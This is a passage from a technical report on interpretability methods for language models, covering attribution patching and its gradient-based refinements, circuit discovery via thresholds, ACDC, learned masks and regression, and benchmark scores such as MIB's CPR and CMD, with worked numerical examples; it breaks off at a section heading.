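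Their own method, PATCHES, tests many combinations of components and repeatedly improves the most promising ones. It favours small circuits that preserve the model's performance when average values or values from other formulas replace the outputs of all other components. For the sine operator, it found a circuit of 57 components that kept the correct operator among the model's top three predictions every time. The circuits for different operators contained 40% to 78% of the model's components.

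For comparison, van Breda and Acar ranked components by what they call direct logit attribution. They started with every component replaced, then restored components in order from the highest-ranked down until performance was good enough. They had to restore almost all the components, and restoring the first 50 did not improve performance.

However, their "direct logit attribution" replaces one component at a time and measures the change in the output. This gives a total effect, unlike the projection method described in this report. They also studied the model's encoder, which processes the data before a separate decoder writes the formula. Encoder components affect the logits only through the decoder, so they have no direct effect to measure.

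The result is therefore evidence against building circuits from individual ablation effects, not against DLA. As with the OR and AND gates, changing one component at a time can miss components that back each other up or that only work together, while testing combinations can reveal both.

### A diagnostic procedure

When a component's DLA score and its ablation effect disagree, the following steps help to find out why:

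1. Calculate the DLA of every component in the intact model.
2. Ablate the component, let the rest of the model respond, and record the drop in the readout. Calculate every component's DLA again at the original scale. If the new scores don't add up to the new readout, the difference is due to normalisation.
3. Look at how the later components' scores changed:

| Change in later components | Drop compared with the original score | Likely explanation |
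|---|---|---|
| Positive scores fall | Larger | Indirect influence |
| Negative scores move towards zero | Smaller | Erasure, or another kind of counterweight |
| Positive scores rise | Smaller | Backup |
| Hardly any change | Larger or smaller | Normalisation |

4. Repeat the ablation with the responding components frozen at their original outputs. If they caused the gap, it should shrink. Then freeze the normalisation scale to test its effect separately.
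5. Try other replacement values, including some between the original and counterfactual activations. A steady change in the later scores suggests that those components always depend on the ablated one, while a sudden jump suggests a backup that switches on.

Individual components and prompts are worth checking even when the DLA score and the drop agree. The two can match by coincidence if a loss of indirect influence cancels out a backup's response.

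## Estimating many patching effects with gradients

Exact patching takes at least one forward pass per component for each pair of prompts. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491 connections between the model's components. Patching every connection on 100 pairs of prompts would take more than three million forward passes. *Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. In a timing test with 100 examples on a single GPU, it scored every connection in 1.6 seconds.

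### Replacing a patch with a gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats a patch as a small step and approximates the model by a straight line over that step. Let $f(a)$ be the readout when a component's output is $a$ and everything after it responds. If the component outputs $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual, the exact total effect of the patch is $f(a') - f(a)$. The estimate is

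$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla f(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(a)$ gives how fast the readout changes with each entry of the component's output. The two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$. The backward pass, which training also uses to adjust a model's weights, computes the gradient for every component at once.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching needs about as much computation as four forward passes, which is 30,000 times less.

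We can try the method on the small network from the path patching example, whose output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$ with $f_0(x)=2x$ and $f_1(a)=\max(0,a-2)$. When the input changes from 1 to 0, the output of $f_0$ falls from 2 to 0. At the original input, each unit of that output adds 1 to the readout directly and 1 through $f_1$, so the gradient is 2 and the estimate is $-2 \times 2 = -4$. The exact effect is −3, because $f_1$ reaches zero halfway through the change and stays there.

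If the normalisation scale is frozen, the gradient for the last MLP is $d/\sigma$, so the estimate is the difference between the MLP's DLA scores on the two prompts. For earlier components, the gradient also includes paths through later components.

Because the estimate is linear, an attention block's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because a later head's change between the prompts may include the effect of an earlier head's change.

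Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and found them accurate for head outputs but inaccurate for the residual stream and the first MLP. Because of normalisation, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream, so replacing the whole stream is too large a step for a gradient to estimate well. Self-repair also causes errors. Patching a name mover may have little effect once the backup heads have fully responded, but the gradient describes only the start of that response and can give the name mover a high score.

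### Scoring connections

A connection, or *edge*, carries the output of one component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges under the name *edge attribution patching*. The score of an edge is

$$(a_u' - a_u)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_v$ is the input of $v$. This estimates the effect of path patching the single route from $u$ to $v$ while everything after $v$ responds. Since $v$ reads a sum of earlier outputs, one gradient at its input serves all the edges that lead into it. Scoring edges therefore takes no more passes than scoring components.

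Syed and colleagues checked the estimates on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates matched exact patching poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they interpret as a sign that the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. But the slope may reflect only scatter, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and the slope equals the correlation when two sets of scores have equal spread.

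The readout also needs a nonzero gradient at the unpatched model. The KL divergence between the patched and unpatched outputs is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so it starts at a minimum. Its gradients there are all zero, and so are the scores. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using measures such as the logit difference.

### Saturation and averaged gradients

The same failure can happen inside the network. Suppose the readout is the output of the OR gate from the path patching section, $f_1(a)=\min(1,a)$. Its input is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The function is flat at 3, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but the exact effect is −1. If we start from the counterfactual prompt instead, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is +3, but the exact effect is +1.

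Attention heads saturate too. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to "Alice" and 1% to "Bob", and the counterfactual prompt reverses these weights. Attention depends on the difference between the two tokens' scores, which falls from 4.6 to −4.6. The attention to "Alice" falls by 0.98, but its gradient with respect to this difference is only 0.0099 at the start, so the estimated change is 0.0099 × (−9.2) ≈ −0.09. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 1%.

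*Integrated gradients* replaces the single gradient with an average over $m$ points along the line between the two values:

$$(a'-a)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \nabla f\Big(a' + \frac{k}{m}(a-a')\Big)$$

With five points, the OR gate's input takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4:

| Estimate | OR gate | Attention to "Alice" |
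|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 0 | −0.09 |
| Five averaged gradients | −1.2 | −0.97 |
| Exact effect | −1 | −0.98 |

With more points, the average approaches the exact effect, because adding up a function's slope along a line gives its total change.

This guarantee holds only if we move each component on its own, which takes a separate set of passes for each one. Zhang and Wang calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching those heads exactly would take only about a thousand forward passes, so there is no reason to use this version instead.

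The practical version, EAP-IG, changes all components together. It blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions and computes gradients at each blend, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes. Each blend takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses five blends. But each component's gradient is computed with all the other components changed too, so its score no longer estimates the effect of patching that component alone.

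An earlier paper, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), identifies two kinds of important component that attribution patching misses: those that act through saturated attention, and those whose positive and negative effects cancel. It adjusts the method for both, uses the resulting estimates to choose which components to patch exactly, and provides a way to bound the probability that important ones remain undetected.

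### RelP: changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the cost of a single gradient but change how the backward pass calculates it. Their rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that redistributes a network's output backwards among its parts. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, the full set of rules works as follows:

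- **Normalisation:** treat the scale $\sigma$ as a constant.
- **Attention:** treat the attention weights as constants, so that a head is a fixed weighted sum.
- **Activation functions:** write the output as the input times a factor, and treat the factor as a constant gate.
- **Products:** halve the gradient through each of the two numbers being multiplied.

The activation rule replaces the slope of the curve with the slope of a line from the origin. In the OR gate, the output is 1 and the input is 3, so the factor is 1/3. Multiplying by the input's change of −3 gives −1, the exact effect. The rule is exact here only because the counterfactual input is 0. If it were 2, the output wouldn't change, but the estimate would be −1/3.

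The rule for products matters in newer models such as Llama and Gemma, whose MLPs multiply each neuron's activation by a second number calculated from the same input. Suppose the two numbers are 3 and 2, and patching an earlier component sets both to 0. Their product falls by 6, but ordinary gradients give $2 \times (-3) + 3 \times (-2) = -12$, which counts the change twice. Halving this gives the correct −6. If the patch set only the first number to 0, the product would still fall by 6, but the halved estimate would be −3.

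Freezing a quantity removes from the estimate any effect that a component has by changing that quantity. With frozen attention weights, a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work mainly this way, by changing the queries of the name movers. Freezing the normalization scale removes the main effect of entropy neurons. With frozen gates, the estimate misses cases where changing a component would switch on an inactive neuron.

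Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. They left the attention weights unfrozen in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the full set of rules works. The table gives the correlation with exact patching for four of the models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
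|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP helped most with the residual stream and MLPs, where estimates from one ordinary gradient are least accurate. Both methods were weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. A high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are the right size, since doubling every estimate would not change the correlation.

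The choice between RelP and averaged gradients can change the attribution considerably. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied RelP (with frozen attention weights) and EAP-IG to the same examples. The rank correlation between their component scores averaged 0.36. Of the components in either method's circuit for a task, 23% were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

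### How large the errors are

The accuracy of estimates from a single gradient varies widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the exact patching effects ($r = 0.09$). Changes to directions in the instructions had the largest positive estimated effect of any type of change, but their exact effect was negative.

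Zhang and Wang measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest exact effects, then divided it by the range of the exact effects. For attribution patching, the result was between 7% and 69%.

To reduce it, they add the next term of the Taylor series. With $\delta = a' - a$, the corrected estimate is

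$$\delta \cdot \nabla f(a) + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the readout. It describes how the gradient itself changes. A program can calculate $H\delta$ with one extra backward pass, without ever writing out $H$. In the attention example, the correction moves the estimate from −0.09 to −0.50, about halfway to the exact −0.98. In the OR gate it does nothing, because the second derivative is also zero on the flat part.

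Zhang and Wang also split the change into five smaller steps and corrected each one. The table shows the error in per cent for some of their combinations. The last column uses the version of integrated gradients that moves one head at a time:

| Model and task | One gradient | One correction | Five corrected steps | Ten averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
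| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

A single correction made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse, because the change was too large for a second-order approximation. Five corrected steps take as much compute as ten averaged gradients. Zhang and Wang compared the two on nine combinations and found no significant difference on seven and a small advantage for the corrected steps on two.

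Curvature alone does not easily explain the errors that remain on factual prompts. The estimate for one head should converge to the exact effect as gradients are averaged over more points, yet on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Either the readout is very uneven along the line, or the estimates and the exact effects differ in some other way. The factual prompts also had an unusual counterfactual, in which a random word from the vocabulary replaced the third token.

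Most of the curvature comes from the network's response after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

Zhang and Wang propose finding unreliable estimates with a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but 64% of the flagged estimates were not off by that much. In GPT-2 small, for example, attribution patching gave head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, an effect of 0.17 and ranked it 27th, while its exact effect of 0.77 ranks seventh. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold, and the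 correction raised its estimate to 0.40 and its rank to 12th.

Patching the flagged components exactly makes more sense than correcting them one by one, because an isolated correction takes two backward passes and an exact patch takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang reduce the computation by calculating $H\delta$ for all components together, but each component's correction then includes its interactions with all the others, which are absent when we patch the component alone.

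### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch some components exactly and use the results to estimate the errors in the gradient estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, most of these errors tend to have the same sign. The method first patches a random sample of components, drawn evenly from those with small and large estimates. It adds the median error in this sample to every unmeasured component's estimate, and uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

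They tested this on MLP neurons in three models, with 256 exact patches per layer. The comparison method used the same running time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by a further 17% to 26% across three tasks. The reduction was 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

The sample has to represent the unmeasured neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine cases. Better estimates also did little to help find the most important neurons, since both methods already identified almost all of the top ten on Gemma.

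With many prompts from one task, the method can learn a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues measured errors for attention heads on calibration prompts and used them to correct the heads' average effects on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. But on IOI it increased the error by 52% in one of the models, perhaps because the calibration measured mainly heads with large estimates. They project that, where the correction helped, an analysis needs between 500 and 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as calibration uses.

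### Why accurate scores can give an inaccurate circuit

These tests all compare an estimate with the exact effect of changing one component while the rest of the model stays intact. But building a circuit means ablating everything outside it at once. Two components can each have an exact effect of zero even though removing both destroys the behaviour, as with the inputs of the OR gate, so a circuit chosen from perfectly accurate scores may leave out both.

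Moving both inputs together gives more useful scores for the OR gate, where $f_0$ supplies 2 of the total input of 3 and the embedding supplies 1. As both inputs shrink towards zero, the gradient is 1 only on the last third of the line. Averaging the gradients therefore gives $f_0$ a score of 2/3 and the embedding 1/3, which add up to the true joint effect of 1. Both scores are wrong as estimates of single patches, but both inputs would stay in the circuit.

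The same mismatch appears in real models. On two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tested, edge attribution patching recovered published circuits better than a search based on exact patches, even though its estimates matched exact effects only weakly. Zhang and Wang found better circuits with five corrected steps than with one gradient or EAP-IG in five of six settings. In the sixth, IOI on Gemma-2-2B, one uncorrected gradient produced the circuits that stayed closest to the full model's behaviour.

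### Choosing a method

Exact patching is the best choice if there is time for one forward pass per component and pair of prompts, because no estimate of a single effect can be more accurate. If there are too many components for that, one gradient is enough to screen heads and neurons. The highest-ranked components then need exact patches, as does a random sample of the low-ranked ones, to estimate how many important components the screen missed.

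Averaging several gradients is worth the extra compute when the patch is large, when attention is saturated or when the readout has no gradient at the starting point. It is also a better way to begin analysing a circuit whose components may compensate for each other. RelP is a less compute-intensive alternative for MLPs and the residual stream, provided that the behaviour doesn't depend on a quantity RelP freezes.

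A correction learned from exact patches is useful when the sizes of thousands of effects matter, not just their ranking. Learning a separate correction for each component is worthwhile only with hundreds or thousands of prompts from the same task. Some of those prompts should be held out and patched exactly to check that the correction reduces the error.

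## Scoring every component or selecting a small set

DLA, patching and gradient estimates all produce a table of hundreds or thousands of scores. Researchers can report the whole table (a dense attribution) or select a small set of components from it (a sparse one). The whole table shows how widely a computation is spread across the model. Researchers who select a small set are claiming that those components are enough to produce the behaviour, and they can test this by ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives.

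### Measuring concentration

Suppose nine components have these scores, which add up to a readout of 8:

$$+6,\quad +4,\quad -4,\quad +2,\quad -1,\quad +1,\quad +1,\quad -1,\quad 0$$

Measures of concentration usually start from the scores' absolute values, which total 20 here. The *top-k share* is the fraction of that total that comes from the $k$ largest. The top three make up 14 of the 20, or 70%. We can also fix the share and count how many components it takes to reach it, which is four for a share of 80%.

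Both of these measures need an arbitrary cutoff. The *effective number of contributors* doesn't:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i |a_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2} = \frac{20^2}{76} \approx 5.3$$

If five components had equal scores and the others had none, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would be exactly 5. The *Hoyer index* puts the same quantity on a scale from 0, when all $n$ components have equal absolute scores, to 1, when a single component has everything:

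$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt{n} - 1} = \frac{3 - 2.29}{2} \approx 0.35$$

The measures can disagree about which of two attributions is more concentrated. Here is the list above next to one with a single score of 12 and eight scores of 1, which also has an absolute total of 20:

| Measure | List above | One 12, eight 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top component | 30% | 60% |
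| Share of the top three | 70% | 70% |
| Components needed for 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Effective number of contributors | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Hoyer index | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The list above is slightly more concentrated by the count for 80%, but much less concentrated by the effective number, because squaring gives the largest scores extra weight. The Hoyer index also depends on the number of components in the table. Adding 16 components with a score of zero would raise it from 0.35 to 0.68 and leave the other measures unchanged.

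Adding signed scores instead of absolute ones can hide cancellation. In list order, the running total is 6, 10, 6, 8, 7, 8, 9, 8, 8. The first two components seem to explain 125% of the readout, and adding the third lowers the figure to 75%. If the components with +4 and −4 are heads in the same layer, a table of layer scores will show zero for two of the three largest contributions. Dividing the net total by the absolute total gives a simple check, here 8/20 = 0.4. A lower ratio means more cancellation, which is why Oskin's net and absolute counts differed.

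### Thresholds and greedy removal

The simplest way to get a sparse attribution is to keep the components with the highest scores, but we first have to decide how to treat negative scores. The top three components by absolute value have scores of +6, +4 and −4, which add up to 6. The top three by signed value have scores of +6, +4 and +2, which add up to 12, 50% more than the full readout of 8. Ranking by absolute value is better suited to explaining everything that affects the answer, because ranking by signed value finds only the components that promote it.

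A threshold also judges every component separately, so it can discard both inputs of the OR gate from the path patching section.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by removing connections one at a time and keeping track of what it has already removed:

1. Start with the full model and visit its components in order from the output back to the input.
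2. For each connection into the current component, replace the signal with its value on a counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full model, for example by KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold, leave the connection patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

The connections that remain form the circuit. With the OR gate, ACDC removes the first input because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit preserves the behaviour but isn't unique, because which input remains depends on the search order.

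ACDC is slow because each test depends on the results of earlier ones, and every connection needs at least one forward pass. Syed and colleagues compared ACDC with edge attribution patching.

### Learned masks

Another approach searches for the whole set at once. We give each component $i$ a mask value $z_i$ between 0 and 1, and pass on a blend of its original output $a_i$ and its counterfactual output $a_i'$:

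$$z_i a_i + (1 - z_i)\,a_i'$$

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term measures how far the blended model departs from the behaviour we want to preserve, and the second penalises large circuits. A component keeps a high mask value only if it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. Because all the masks are trained together, the training accounts for interactions between components. For example, if two components are redundant, the objective favours keeping only one.

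A mask can settle at 0.4, which leaves a component neither in the circuit nor out of it. *Edge pruning* discourages this with a random mask that often equals exactly 0 or 1. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use this version:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\Big), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2s - 0.1)\big)$$

$u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\log\alpha$ is the learned score. When $u$ is 0.5, a score of 3 gives a mask of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −3 gives 0. The mask can be exactly 0 or 1 because the formula for $z$ includes stretching and clipping.

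The mask shows which connections matter but not their sign, meaning whether each one supports or opposes the answer. Mondorf and colleagues recover the sign either from earlier gradient scores or from the gradient of the circuit's performance with respect to the mask.

### Regression on random ablations

We can also ablate many random sets of components and fit a model that predicts the readout from the components left intact:

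$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is intact and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the component's score. *Lasso* regression adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i|\theta_i|$, which sets small coefficients to exactly zero and so produces a sparse attribution. *Elastic net* adds a second penalty on the squared coefficients, which makes the fit more stable. With a light penalty, most coefficients stay above zero in size and the attribution is dense.

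Each coefficient reflects a component's average effect over many damaged versions of the model, so it depends on how much of the model we ablate. Take an OR gate and an AND gate, each with two components and a readout of 1 when both are intact. Without any penalty, each component gets these scores:

| Gate | Ablating it alone | Regression, 12.5% ablated | Regression, 75% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
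| OR | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| AND | 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |

In the OR gate, a component affects the output only when the other is ablated, which happens more often when we ablate more components. Heavy ablation is therefore good at finding redundant components but understates the importance of components that work only in combination.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used elastic net where ablating single heads had failed. To find which heads carry information from the image to the text, they asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They ablated a head by replacing the keys and values it reads from the image with averages over 100 other images. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

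For each photograph, Kim and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times with a random 75% of the heads ablated. They fitted the regression to 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. On average it explained between 77% and 92% of the variance in the answer's logit, depending on the model. Rewording the question also changed the coefficients little. But the method needs a lot of computation, about 0.8 GPU-hours per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 160 GPU-hours for all 200.

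A linear model can't represent an interaction. The output of the OR gate is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, and no choice of coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ reproduces the last term. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to the results of random ablations and extracts the important interactions from the trees. In tests that masked words, sentences or image patches, it predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than lasso, which stopped improving as the number of ablations grew. In a test on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, knowing the interactions made it possible to remove more heads than lasso did.

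### Faithfulness and completeness

A selected set needs a test that doesn't depend on how we selected it. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when we ablate everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. *Completeness* reverses the test. We ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact and calculate the same ratio. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the result should be close to 0.

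Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the full model and −3 with every component ablated. The circuit alone gives 2.4, so its faithfulness is 5.4/6 = 0.9. The model without the circuit gives 0.6, so the completeness score is 3.6/6 = 0.6. The circuit can nearly do the task by itself, but the components we left out can also do much of it without the circuit.

Kim and colleagues counted how many heads each method needed to reach a faithfulness above 0.8 and a completeness score below 0.2. For both, their regression needed fewer heads than ranking them by single ablations, by attention to the image, or at random. It also needed fewer when the training runs ablated more than half the heads, as we would expect from the OR gate.

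However, reaching the completeness threshold took many more heads than reaching the faithfulness threshold, especially in larger models. If the heads' contributions simply added up, removing a set with a faithfulness of 0.8 would leave exactly 0.2, and both thresholds would require the same number of heads. The gap is therefore evidence of redundancy. It also shows the limits of the regression's good fit, which Kim and colleagues measured only with 75% of the heads ablated.

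Wang and colleagues use a stricter test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond similarly when the same components are removed from both. Their IOI circuit failed this test.

### Comparing methods with MIB

Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so comparing two methods at one size can favour either of them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues created, instead evaluates a series of circuits that keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. To compare different kinds of circuit, it counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. MIB then calculates two areas from the curve of faithfulness against the proportion $k$ of connections kept:

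$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favours the correct answer, so higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) measures how far this preference is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Including negative components, such as the negative name movers, lowers CPR but may be necessary for a good CMD.

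The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Here is the faithfulness of circuits from two imaginary rankings of the connections:

| Ranking | Up to 10% kept | 20% kept | 50% kept | 100% kept | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.75 |

Ranking A matches the model at every size. Ranking B has nothing useful in its first 10% of connections and then overshoots the model, yet its CPR is higher.

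Mueller and colleagues tested existing methods on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Here are some of their CMD scores:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| One gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
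| Averaged gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| One gradient, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but far worse than the gradient methods on Qwen. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and partly because it tests each connection in an otherwise intact model, which can miss interactions. But accounting for interactions doesn't guarantee a better circuit, since the learned mask is fitted over many connections together and still wasn't the best overall. Selecting whole components did poorly throughout, at least partly because each component counts as many connections.

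### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best entry started edge pruning from EAP-IG scores, trained the masks for 1,000 steps, then averaged the result with three sets of gradient scores. Across three combinations of model and task, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG. Averaging only the gradient scores also gave 1.59, so the improvement seems to have come from adding the trained masks. The average CMD was 0.03 for both EAP-IG and the best entry. The combined method therefore found circuits that favoured the correct answer more strongly but didn't match the model more closely.

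A second team changed how connections are selected using EAP-IG scores. It recalculated the scores on resampled training data and discarded connections whose scores did not keep a stable sign. It also reserved a fixed part of each circuit for the connections with the largest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores had the largest absolute values. This method achieved some of the best CMD scores in the competition, but it did worse than EAP-IG on the colour questions with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.14.

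The remaining team scored whole paths from input to output. This method's CMD on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen, which is not much better than a random ranking. The competition had too few entries, and their results were too uneven, to establish that one way of selecting connections is best.

### Matryoshka Attribution

An ordinary learned mask gives a circuit of one size, and a different size requires more training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one set of scores for all sizes at once:

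1. Give all $n$ components a score of zero.
2. Pick a random budget $k$ between 1 and $n-1$.
3. Add the same constant $c_k$ to every score $s_i$ and apply the sigmoid function to get the mask values, choosing the constant so that they add up to $k$.
4. Run the model with each component's output blended with its counterfactual value, as in other mask methods.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to favour the original answer, then return to step 2 with a new budget and a new pair of prompts.

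The mask values are

$$z_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i z_i = k$$

With three components that have scores of 2, 0 and −2, they come out as follows:

| Budget | Constant | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | +1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The budget fixes the size of the circuit, so the method needs no size penalty. Every mask value rises with the budget, so smaller circuits are contained in larger ones. After a single training step, the scores are on average equivalent to a version of integrated gradients, and further training can correct them.

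The result is a score for every component, but it is meant to be used for selecting small sets. Only the ranking of the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score would leave every mask unchanged, so a component's share of the total and the effective number of contributors have no meaning here.

Applied to connections, the method has an average CPR of 5.6 on MIB's official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It leads on every combination of model and task, by between 46% and 343%. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full model does, relative to the fully ablated model. Such circuits can't be close copies of the model. Their CMD, the average distance of faithfulness from 1, must be at least 4.6, far worse than the 0.7 or so of a random ranking. This is consistent with the training objective,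 which was to make the logit difference as large as possible. The score shows that the method is very good at finding components that promote an answer and leaving out those that oppose it, but it doesn't show that the method has found the model's full algorithm.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because faithfulness has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can make up for poor values at others. They also criticise it for depending almost entirely on large circuits. Circuits with 10% to 100% of the connections determine 90% of the score, while those with 0.1% to 1% determine less than 1%. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from around 0 with half the connections to 1 with all of them.

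A proposed measure called *compactness* is based on how often a circuit of each size gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual answer, a rate that can't exceed 100%. It averages these rates over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so sizes from 0.1% to 1% count as much as sizes from 10% to 100%. Matryoshka Attribution has a much smaller lead by this measure. It is ahead of integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly behind for others, although choosing small budgets more often during training puts it ahead.

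Ordinary masks trained for a single size had high CPR but worse compactness than one uncorrected gradient. Training them at many sizes improved both, but took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution and still didn't match it. The methods' rankings differed mainly for MLPs; even the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did.

### Forty heads among a thousand small effects

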